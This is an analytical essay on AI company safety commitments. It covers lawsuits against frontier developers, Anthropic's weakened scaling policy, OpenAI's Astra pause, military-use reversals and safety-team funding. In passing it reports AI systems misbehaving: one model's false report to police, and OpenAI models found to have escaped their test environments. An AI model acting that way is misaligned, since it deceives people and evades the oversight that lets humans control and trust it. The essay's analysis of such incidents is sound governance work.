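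How much an act changes depends partly on what everyone else does. If Anthropic closed tomorrow and its competitors took over its customers and staff, d might be close to zero, or negative if they were less careful. Amodei gives this reply, and it is a good answer to the demand that Anthropic shut down, but a much weaker one to demands that don't require anyone to slow down alone. For example, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urges Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign a call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would bind everybody, so signing wouldn't put a company behind its competitors in the meantime. Executives can reasonably call for collective action that they wouldn't take alone, just as people vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, though the essay raises the concern that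 this is awkward. A sincere executive might still refuse to sign because he thinks a prohibition would hand the technology to states that ignored it, but then he should tell the public which rule he would support.

Delay would also mean that people die of diseases AI might have cured. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to 30 million deaths, equivalent in expectation to a 0.375% chance of killing eight billion people. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes about a twenty-seventh of that risk, which is a low bar for a year of extra safety research. A permanent ban is harder to justify. Removing the whole 10% risk would save 800 million lives in expectation, enough to justify at most about 27 years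 of delay. Counting future generations would change that answer enormously, and people disagree about whether to count them.

The risks from frontier AI fall on eight billion people, and nobody has asked them whether they accept. A patient may accept a 10% chance of dying in an experimental operation, but a surgeon may not impose that risk on people in the waiting room, even if the operation would benefit them on average. The companies' owners also collect much of the gain but can lose only what they have invested. If a company worth a trillion dollars caused $20 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a twentieth of the loss. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore spend too little on safety, even if it estimated the danger perfectly.

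The argument from proportion therefore only weakly supports one company stopping alone, but it strongly supports a joint delay and any steps that make the work safer or the public better informed without depending on competitors. Believing there is even a fairly small chance of catastrophe would justify much more of this than companies would find comfortable.

### A lawsuit built on the warnings

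On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, took a version of this argument to court in San Francisco, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI business of Musk's SpaceX. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They also want to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable systems (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

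Nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices in general. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's computers. They also claim to have been injured themselves, because dealing with the threat has forced them to divert resources from other work.

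The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes much of its evidence from the companies' own words. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. It also cites Amodei's 25% figure, a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and a document Anthropic filed that week for its share sale, which warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

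The plaintiffs overreach when they say that the defendants as a group put intolerably high odds on extreme devastation. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", and the remarks they quote from Zuckerberg mention only "many important concerns". Warnings can also show only that a company knew about a danger, not that it broke a law, so the plaintiffs will probably depend more on incidents, such as the false report that one of Anthropic's models submitted to the Philadelphia police. An earlier suit in Hawaii, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, had also relied on warnings by OpenAI's leaders, and lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful in September about suing to prevent an AI disaster. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the new claims and no defendant had filed a response.

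The order they want would bind the leading American developers together, so the companies couldn't object that a lone halt achieves nothing, though they could still object that it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* describes a suit accusing the companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that when Amodei and many employees of AI companies asked the American government in July to support an international slowdown, critics complained that the industry wanted the government to halt work it could halt itself. Any one company could halt its own work, but the antitrust suit suggests why the companies might need a government's help to halt together.

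Such lawsuits could lead executives to say less, but a company selling shares must still tell investors about serious risks. Because those disclosures are required, Anthropic's warning about insurance is weaker evidence of private fear than an essay Amodei chose to write. The defendants' arguments in court may be more revealing. If Anthropic's lawyers called catastrophe speculative, they would contradict its chief executive, though lawyers often make any argument that might win.

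### How sincere people come to do too little

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because regulators, funders and the public expect them to. Following all of those rules would get in the way of the work, so organisations let their daily practice differ from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling, and avoid checking too closely how far the two differ. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because staff can assume in good faith that the rules are working elsewhere in the organisation.

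In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policies that staff ignore in practice from policies that staff carry out faithfully but that don't serve their purpose. They expected the second kind to become more common as outside scrutiny made it harder to ignore a policy altogether.

Meta's conduct may undercut its whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute found the policy reasonable on paper, but judged that Meta discourages dissent in practice, partly by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a company could protect employees who report a danger internally, as its policy requires, and still pursue former employees who criticise it in public. But engineers deciding whether to speak up will take into account how the company treated others who did.

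A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It can fail even when the company follows it. Suppose a company promises to test whether a model can help to make biological weapons. It runs the test, gets an alarming score, publishes it, and releases the model. If the framework didn't specify which score would block a release, the company has kept to it. The Future of Life Institute says that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, and that other companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigns on AI risk and may be a severe judge, but anyone can check whether a framework includes a numerical threshold. Karpf's underpaid evaluators would be the same sort of failure, since Anthropic could keep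 its promise to admit them and still learn nothing it didn't want to hear.

Decoupling explains how a company can look more careful than it is, and commercial pressure helps explain why it isn't more careful. That pressure comes partly from the prisoner's dilemma among developers and partly from investors. In September, Connor Martin observed in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, when both companies were preparing to sell shares.

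Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Karpf had faulted Amodei for not delaying Anthropic's, so Altman does better by that test, even though Karpf trusts him less than Amodei. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, so it would be better to drop the test than to revise one's opinion of the two men.

The remaining explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people reach a convenient conclusion by demanding more evidence for the inconvenient one. It hasn't persuaded everyone at these companies that AI is safe, as Hubinger and Nanda show, but it may affect what they think anyone can do about the danger. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* caricatures worried people who thought they were clever enough to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, yet considered it delusional to try to coordinate a slowdown. Martin sees a "collective fatalism"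 in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually build whatever can be built. An employee who accepts this can fear AI and still keep their job and shares. The belief may be true, but its convenience is a reason to ask how hard the people who hold it have looked for alternatives.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these explanations predict a worried company that does too little, but they differ on when it would do more. If staff are ignoring the company's policies, inspectors with access to its records should find skipped steps, and conduct should improve once inspections begin. If staff are following policies that don't work, inspectors will find no skipped steps. They would have to ask which test result would have stopped a release, and whether one ever has. OpenAI can now cite GPT-6.1 Astra as a case where one did.

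A company that hurries only because of its competitors should slow down as its lead grows, and should welcome rules that bind everyone. If it hurries because of investors, it should become more cautious when it needs their money less, even if its competitors are just as close. OpenAI has delayed its share sale, while Anthropic was still amending its own filing in November, so comparing how the two handle safety problems over the coming months would be a rough test. But they differ in so many other ways that only a large contrast would be informative. Pressure from investors is a poor excuse for Meta, because Zuckerberg controls most of the votes.

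Motivated reasoning is the hardest to detect, since the people doing it can't see it either. One sign would be a standard of evidence that keeps moving in the company's favour, which Stewart thought he had found at Anthropic. An innocent explanation for that shift is that three years of research showed alignment to be easier than Anthropic had feared. If so, the company should be able to name the findings that changed its mind, and similarly expert researchers who own no shares in it should find them about as reassuring as the company does.

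## Whether promises hold when they become costly

A company can guard against motivated reasoning by writing down in advance which test result would make it stop. Its executives then have less room to decide later that the result isn't alarming. From 2023 the leading developers published safety frameworks on roughly this principle. Several included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if their safeguards weren't ready. By July 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated theirs, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Many critics call it breaking promises, though a company can sometimes move the goalposts without breaking a promise.

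### Broken, revised, or too vague to break

A company breaks a promise if it acts against that promise while it is still in force. Anthropic did this in a small way in 2024, when it finished one round of model tests three days late after promising to test every three months. Anthropic (2026) still lists this lapse and three others on the web page where it logs changes to its safety policy.

A company revises a promise openly if it announces the change before acting against the old version. Nobody can accuse it of a breach, but people who relied on the promise may be no better off than if the company had simply broken it. For example, an airline that cancels a flight by email the night before, as its terms allow, has been open with its passengers but still leaves them stranded.

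Other promises are so vague that no conduct would clearly violate them. In Anthropic's early years, some employees told people worried about AI that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls hearing versions of this and believing them, and says that others made career decisions because of them. Anthropic's models later became the frontier, and people who complained were told that the company had never made such a promise. Most of the evidence is in private conversations, so outsiders can't settle who is right.

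Vague promises are the safest for a company to make, so a clean record may only mean that its promises were carefully worded. Anthropic could be three days late only because it had specified the number of months between tests. It responded by extending the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed and worse tests. That may well be true, but the longer interval also made the promise easier to keep.

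### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. It consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Each set of safeguards had an AI Safety Level, such as ASL-2 or the stricter ASL-3. Anthropic also promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

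The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 2.0, of October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The commitment to pause was conditional from then on, though many people still treated it as binding.

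Anthropic amended its policy twice in 2025 shortly before the requirements it changed would have applied. It had promised to work out the tests for each level by the time its models reached the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March, and its models reached ASL-3 that May. On 14 May it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were capable of a theft. This reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic made the change in the same month the requirement would have applied, which is grounds for some suspicion.

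Anthropic did then bring in the ASL-3 safeguards, so the policy held when compliance was expensive but affordable. This is the best evidence that the policy changed its behaviour. To comply, Anthropic developed classifiers, which are programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block material that could help with chemical or biological weapons. It switched them on without proof that its models had crossed the threshold requiring them, because it could no longer rule this out.

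The next threshold was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would require the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing aims of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, and two weeks later it abolished the threshold.

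### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the company's promise to pause, regardless of what other developers did, whenever its safeguards fell behind. Protections that Anthropic had promised to adopt by itself, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections it already had.

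Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". He denied that this was "any kind of U-turn". Anthropic was blunter with Business Insider, confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment" to pause, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026).

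Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation in its announcement. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. The US government had lost interest in regulation, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards required at later levels. Anthropic considered defining those levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for rejecting the looser definitions, because hardly anyone would have noticed them.

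Version 3.0 replaced the pause with two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic must publish and which lists goals it describes as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments. By April it had met two of them by launching some security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. The first goal only required starting projects, which is much easier than finishing them, and Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

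Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explaining why it thinks the models' benefits justify their dangers. If that justification relies on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic could therefore announce that a model was seriously dangerous and release it anyway, provided it followed this procedure.

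Anthropic has to show a report to outside reviewers only if it covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and if Anthropic has redacted the public version so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Insiders decide whether both conditions hold. Anthropic has since strengthened these rules by allowing the trustees, from April, to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer.

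### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any competitor's better safeguard that would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor, but this may not include a delay.

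In a close race with at least one careless competitor, neither promise to delay applies. Anthropic describes more or less this race when it explains why it can't slow down alone. The coordination game described earlier suggests that a company very afraid of catastrophe should need only modest assurance about its competitors. Anthropic wants strong evidence about all of them, and admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to assess them.

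In April, Anthropic revised the policy to make clear that it might pause in other cases too. In the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company says it "would strongly consider pausing". Outsiders could not show that it had failed to strongly consider a pause. When Anthropic delayed a training run that November, no promise required it to.

Version 3.4 also changed who may read the full Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary security clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the contents are very sensitive and the company has grown. Even if the reason is a good one, the change is a loss, since staff who can compare the full report with the public one are among the few people able to notice a misleading omission.

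### Whether a promise its author can rewrite is a commitment

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed version 3.0 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, disliked it at first but later changed their minds. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for careless competitors, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

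They also have serious reservations. A pause would have warned governments in a way that a published report admitting unacceptable risk won't. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic could also have bound itself with promises that were easy to keep and that no competitor could exploit, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

They leave out the option of both publishing the new reports and keeping the old promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answers that the old policy put pressure on the staff who assessed the models to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could have forced the company to stop. That is a real problem, but it is a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold rather than a reason to have no threshold.

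On LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety, users disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever made a commitment. Years earlier, a critic had complained there that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had been right, because the policy did state the conditions and he had never claimed they wouldn't change.

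Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but said that in his experience people who pointed this out were dismissed or insulted, and that the company benefited from the impression that the policy was more binding. When an Anthropic researcher said that the company was working out which firm commitments had the most leverage, Habryka replied that a commitment isn't firm "if you are just playing around with different commitments".

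Karnofsky concedes some of this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily get the impression the company was binding itself. Drake Thomas, another employee, told critics that the early versions had "decision-critical ambiguities you could drive a truck through". He also said that he and his colleagues had made the promises sound more ironclad than they were and deserved criticism for it.

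Habryka is right about what readers could reasonably believe, and Hubinger's defence draws too fine a distinction. Someone who says "I will stop at the red line" is promising to stop, as well as saying where the line is. But a promise can count even if it can be changed. People can amend constitutions and contracts, and these still bind because amending them takes time or needs the consent of somebody who may refuse. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its policy with the approval of its own board, in consultation with the trustees, and a new version can take effect on the day it appears.

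Even some of Anthropic's harshest critics accept the defence that revising a promise openly is more honest than breaking it quietly. Habryka thinks the original policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change in advance, but thinks it still broke its word and should lose trust as a result. He now wants its staff to describe their plans as things they "intend" to do. These positions are consistent. Someone who promises to lend a friend a car and then finds that the brakes are faulty should both withdraw the offer and apologise.

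How honest the revision was depends partly on when Anthropic knew it was coming. Thomas says staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, thirteen months before the public could. In the meantime, Anthropic issued two smaller revisions and kept the pause commitment. Early discussions aren't decisions, and policies take a long time to write, but during those months people outside the company were choosing jobs and arguing about laws on the assumption that the promise meant roughly what it appeared to mean.

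### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic was unusual mainly in how openly it retreated. OpenAI revised its own framework in April 2025, and announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more careful than the other developer.

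Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, raised the possibility of putting a model on hold if it reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk until it had reduced the risk. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted both companies among those that had since weakened or eliminated such promises.

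Each of these competitor clauses is sensible on its own, because a precaution protects nobody if it only hands the market to a careless company, but together they are fragile. By April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made at least some of their safeguards depend on what other developers did, so a single reckless company could have given all three an excuse to relax them. Several companies might have done so. In July 2026 the institute's reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

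OpenAI's framework also shows that a detailed document can commit a company to little. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows these policies closely, welcomed its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models. But in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* he objected that OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and also decides what is sufficient, will rarely conclude that it has broken its promise.

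### The retreat from bans on military use

Companies' promises about war were shorter and clearer, but companies also dropped or loosened most of them. Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms banned using its models for "military and warfare". It then deleted those words, though it still prohibited using the models to develop weapons, and by the end of the year it was working with the defence company Anduril on counter-drone systems. Anthropic began making exceptions to its terms for some government agencies in 2024. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors, although its licence prohibited military use by anyone else.

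Google's reversal was the most striking. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025, in a post co-written by Hassabis which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The promise had lasted more than six years, probably because it was short enough for any employee to quote. Max Tegmark told Axios that companies no longer kept away from military work as they once had.

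Each of these companies gave up an unambiguous rule once governments became valuable customers that competitors were willing to serve. These reversals are better evidence about whether the companies' promises last than about whether they take AI seriously. They are poor evidence that the companies don't, since a sincere fear of authoritarian states could also explain them, and the war in Ukraine changed many people's minds about defence work.

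In the week that Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, the Pentagon was demanding that it drop its remaining limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept the limits, although Firstpost reported that it stood to lose a $200 million contract and might be put on a government blacklist. A source told reporters that the timing of the new policy was unrelated to the dispute.

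In one week, the same Anthropic executives gave up one promise because of competition and kept another despite a direct threat. The limits on military use covered two specific things that a customer was then requesting, and Anthropic could keep them by refusing. Keeping the pause commitment would have meant stopping its main business for an unknown period, on ambiguous evidence. Mowshowitz concludes that an AI company's stand on an issue today deserves more trust than its promise to take one later.

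### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments were voluntary, like the promises some of the companies had made to the White House a year earlier. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which the risk from a model became intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below those thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to be open about how they were putting these commitments into practice.

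The deadline worked surprisingly well. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published frameworks, or new versions of them, in the week or so before the Paris summit. But xAI's was only a draft, and the company took about six months to finish it instead of the three it had given itself.

The promise of openness fared worse. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, Google's equivalent of OpenAI's system cards. It published a short one about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about safety. Google said that the release had been experimental and that it would publish full documentation once the model was generally available. In an open letter in August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and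 that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

That reply missed the point of the complaint, because testing a model isn't the same as telling the public what the tests found. But the parliamentarians couldn't prove a breach either, because the Seoul text gave no deadline for reporting on a particular model and didn't define a release. OpenAI used a similar loophole that April. Particle.news' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework to Allow Adjustments Based on Competitor Actions* notes that OpenAI faced criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one. The Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds is just as hard to enforce. Anthropic signed it but no longer makes such a promise in its own policy, and nobody can hold the company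 accountable for the difference.

### What made some promises last

Deadlines helped, as the rush before Paris shows, but only with promises to publish something. A promise to stop needs a threshold precise enough for people to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The best example so far is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes what a "Critical" model could do in each area. In cybersecurity, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

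In August 2026 OpenAI decided that an unreleased model, Astra, might be Critical under its framework, and for the first time it paused some of its development work over safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed it to do so. A pause is expensive, and this one followed a rule that OpenAI had published sixteen months earlier, so it is stronger evidence of seriousness than a pause with no prior commitment behind it. However, OpenAI also decides when the safeguards it has specified are sufficient. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it was preparing a new version of the framework while its largest planned training run was on hold. By 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, OpenAI was describing the safeguards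 it would use when releasing it.

Outside checks are newer. Without them, numerical pledges are of limited use. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could measure whether it kept its 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing power to safety research. In September 2026, Altman promised to let evaluators work inside OpenAI, and the company put this into practice about two months later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, named four organisations that would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards, including METR and Apollo Research. It also set rules on publication, disputes and conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods, which may ease Karpf's worry that evaluators will be seeking jobs. This promise was quick and fairly easy to keep, and Anthropic had made it too. The harder test will come when an evaluator wants to publish something that OpenAI would prefer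 to keep quiet.

Of the things that make companies keep their promises, penalties are the rarest. Nobody fined Google over Gemini or Anthropic over the pause, and the main consequence for Anthropic was the anger of people who had trusted it. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a breach can now be illegal. But the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to write rules that are easy to follow. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, so it can keep revising its Responsible Scaling Policy.

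A notice period would hinder a sincere company little. If Anthropic had to announce any weakening of its policy a year in advance, it could still correct mistakes, and tighten the rules at any time. But it could not have abolished a threshold two weeks after struggling to show that its latest model was below it.

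## What they spend on safety and on studying society

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI far more capable than people. The company admitted that nobody there knew how to do this yet, and promised the team a fifth of its computing power. If OpenAI kept that promise, it would be strong evidence that the company took safety seriously, because chips are scarce and those used for safety research can't be used at the same time to train the next product.

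### The Superalignment pledge

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI never gave its safety team the computing power it had promised. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that its computing budget had come nowhere near 20%. OpenAI allocated chips every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

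Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI may have meant the pledge when it made it, and the team later suffered because of an unrelated quarrel. The pledge looks much less sincere if the shortage was there from the start. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly, on resigning in May 2024, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

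The pledge was also badly defined. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", spread over four years, and nobody told the team whether that meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. Because the pledge left out computing power secured later, OpenAI could have kept it and still given the team a tiny share of the total. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled it annually. Over four years it would have 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. A team that received 5 units a year would get 20 of them, or 0.5%. Even at 20 units a year, it would get only 2%.

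Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing the models it was building and less on theories about future ones. That is a respectable view about research, but it doesn't justify giving safety fewer chips. That summer Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving safety at least 20% of its computing resources "across the entire company". This commitment could be weaker than the old pledge it resembles, because safety across a whole company can include the filters that stop ChatGPT from using profanity with children, which OpenAI would have needed anyway.

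### What became of the later teams

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher quoted by Fortune (2024). One of them, co-founder John Schulman, went to Anthropic. Moves like his took expertise away from OpenAI but did not reduce the number of people in the industry who work on safety.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, broke up that October when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. The team's economists went to work under the company's new chief economist, and the rest moved to other teams.

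A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. It had seven members, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and its purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. TechCrunch, in a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, described its job as communicating that mission to the public and to staff. The Next Web calls the team Superalignment's successor, which overstates its importance. OpenAI moved the seven to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist".

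Achiam, Johannes Heidecke (the head of safety systems) and Chloé Bakalar (the head of ethics) had all left by mid-August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Those models had just been found to have escaped from their test environments.

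A company may disband a team because it no longer cares about the work or because it wants other people to do it. A decent argument for merging safety teams into research is that the people training a model can fix a fault as they go, while a separate team may not find it until the week before launch. The argument against is that safety researchers would then report to someone whose success depends on finishing the model. Careful and careless companies can both cite the first argument, so the announcement of a merger is weak evidence either way. Better evidence is whether the team's members are still working on the same problem a year later, whether they kept their chips, and whether anyone can still successfully object to a launch.

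By these tests Superalignment looks neglected, mainly because executives were refusing its requests well before they disbanded it. AGI Readiness is a mixed case. Its economists got a senior boss, but no successor has visibly taken over the job of telling OpenAI's leaders whether they are ready. Mission Alignment was so small, and so far from technical work, that its end is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats dangerous models, though it is better evidence of how much the company wanted a group whose job was to remind other employees of the mission. The 2026 reorganisation has one point in its favour so far, which is that somebody at OpenAI could still stop a launch. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds a few weeks after Heidecke left.

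### What the companies disclose

No frontier AI company publishes what it spends on safety, and hardly any will say how many people work on it. For its July 2026 report the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to describe their technical safety teams and to give the approximate number of researchers and engineers in each. These are the results:

| Company | Answer on the size of its safety teams |
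|---|---|
| OpenAI | Named two groups and eight subteams or projects, without numbers |
| Anthropic | Named four teams "and more", without numbers |
| Meta | Named two teams, without numbers |
| Google DeepMind | Returned the survey, but no answer to this question appears |
| Z.ai | "10+" |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Did not return the survey |

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, was the only company to say how many safety staff it has, and it was counting people who work on immediate product safety, such as blocking attempts to trick its models. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company might withhold its number even if its team is large, because competitors and recruiters would like to know it too. But the larger companies publish far more sensitive information, including descriptions of how their own models misbehave.

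Selling shares to the public may not reveal much about what these companies spend on safety. Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the American regulator in June (Anthropic, 2026), and NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would delay its own sale. A prospectus contains audited accounts, but American accounting rules require a company to state what it spends on research and development, not how much of that is for safety.

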